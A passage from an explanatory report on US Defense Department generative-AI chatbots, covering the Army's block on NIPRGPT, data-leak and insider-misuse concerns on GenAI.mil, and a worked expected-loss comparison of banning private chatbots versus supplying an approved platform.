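The Army's block on NIPRGPT was unusual because another service had approved the tool. Gabriel Chiulli, the Army official who later criticised the prototype battlefield network, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that an internal survey had found soldiers using experimental chatbots in ways that put Army data at risk. He also thought NIPRGPT's login page had so many disclaimers that users might not know what was allowed. His superior, Leonel Garciga, said the chatbot had been good for training but was not secure enough for personal information and sensitive contract data (Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI*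 (2025)).

The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT FAQ*, by contrast, states that the chatbot had an authorisation to operate, had active protections for CUI, and could be used for operational work. Both services were acting within DoD policy, which encourages but does not require system owners to accept each other's authorisations.

Chiulli rejected relying on clearer guidance alone. "Soldiers will soldier", he said, meaning that they will use any useful tool whose website they can reach. Supporters of approved tools make the same observation, but Chiulli used it to justify a technical block. The Army imposed the block and within weeks opened its own workspace, built on Ask Sage, so its staff still had an approved chatbot.

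### What a shared platform collects

In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, says an AI given too little secret information cannot do its job, but warns: "Feed it enough, it knows too much". Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, gave the example of an Iraq specialist who could suddenly ask the AI for the real names of informants in Asia.

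Raymond's company, Unstructured, prepares documents for systems that let a model search only what its user is cleared to read. Such a system would stop the Iraq specialist from searching files outside their clearance, but it would not resolve Harding's dilemma. If a shipment to Iraq matters only because of a report in the China library, neither specialist's assistant can connect the two.

GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so it should hold no informants' names. But Michael Aaron Cody, an independent writer on defence policy, argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) that mass adoption still weakens security by creating more credentials to steal, more stored projects and more connections between systems. He also expects users to become less careful as they get used to chatting with the platform, and doubts that training can prevent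 this.

Cody's example is the War Thunder players who posted restricted military material on the video game's forums to win arguments about weapons. The comparison fits only in part, because those players made the material public, whereas a captain who pastes too much into GenAI.mil has put it on a DoD system. She has made a future breach worse, but she may not have disclosed anything to an outsider yet.

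Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI sells offline models to the military, told DefenseScoop that even on a military site, people paste in planning details and internal emails to get a better answer. Several service members told the publication that they did not know who could see their prompts.

An approved platform can also leave data behind when it closes. As NIPRGPT's shutdown approached, the DoD told users to move any important content to official storage, but the Air Force had not given them an export tool, DefenseScoop reported. The shutdown memo did not make clear what would happen to content that users did not move. The Air Force said its established rules on records and security applied.

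### Misuse by insiders

Mieke Eoyang, deputy assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy under President Biden, is more concerned about authorised users who mean harm. She argues in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* (2025) that a disgruntled service member could ask an AI tool how to evade security and sell classified data. Edward Snowden, who leaked National Security Agency files in 2013, had years to learn the agency's systems. A tool trained on network designs might help a novice find security gaps much sooner. Hackers with a stolen login could ask it the same questions.

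She does not want the DoD to slow down. She proposes models that recognise suspicious requests and block them, redirect them or alert a commander. Only an approved tool can do this for the DoD, since a private chatbot has no link to the chain of command. But staff who expect the platform to report them may go back to private chatbots, even if they only want help with an embarrassing mistake.

In Blaze News' *Swarms of killer robots*, Saltsman replied to her that the department was not afraid of AI and complained that people "clueless on technology" had held influential posts. The article presents his offline chatbot as an answer to her worries about information loss. An offline model keeps prompts away from an outside company, but it would still answer a disgruntled soldier's questions and could not alert anyone until it reconnected.

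### Weighing many small leaks against one large one

The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. The expected loss from leaks in a year is

expected loss = number of incidents × average loss per incident

Supplying a tool may reduce the number of leaks while making the worst one much larger. A ban may do the reverse.

The figures in this example are invented. Under a ban, staff leak sensitive text through private chatbots 1,000 times a year, and each leak does 10 units of harm. An approved platform cuts these leaks to 300, but there is some chance each year that an intruder steals everything stored on it, which would do 200,000 units of harm.

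| Policy | Harm from small leaks | Expected harm from a platform breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Approved platform, 1% yearly chance of a breach | 300 × 10 = 3,000 | 0.01 × 200,000 = 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Approved platform, 5% yearly chance of a breach | 300 × 10 = 3,000 | 0.05 × 200,000 = 10,000 | 13,000 |

The platform is better if the yearly chance of a breach is below 3.5%. If new users caused 4,000 minor spills inside the platform, each doing half a unit of harm, that threshold would fall to 2.5%.

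A first year without a catastrophic breach is weak evidence of which row is closer to the truth. Cody acknowledged in September 2026 that none had followed the rollout. A platform with a 5% chance of such a breach each year would have a 95% chance of avoiding one in its first year and about a 60% chance of avoiding one for ten years.

How much a breach exposes depends partly on how the platform stores its data. Suppose the DoD splits the platform into 20 separate stores, each with a twentieth of the data and the same 1% chance of a breach. If harm is proportional to the amount stolen, the expected loss does not change, because there would be 20 times as many breaches on average, each exposing a twentieth as much data. But military information tends to be worth more in combination, like the squadron's fuel order, hotel booking and leave notice, so splitting the data would help unless all 20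 stores shared the same flaw.

The DoD can both supply a good approved tool and block the worst alternatives, as the Army did. Butler recommends this combination for government agencies. In the example, blocking might further reduce the 300 remaining leaks without adding anything to the platform.

The figures needed for this comparison are missing. The DoD has not published how many of its staff used private chatbots before and after GenAI.mil opened, what they put into them, or how many spills have occurred on the platform. Outsiders also cannot estimate the chance of a breach, or how much old material an intruder would find. DefenseScoop described the department as "broadly unforthcoming" about how it was resolving concerns. The department does publish the number of users, but that number does not separate people who gave up a private chatbot from people who had never put a document into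 AI before.
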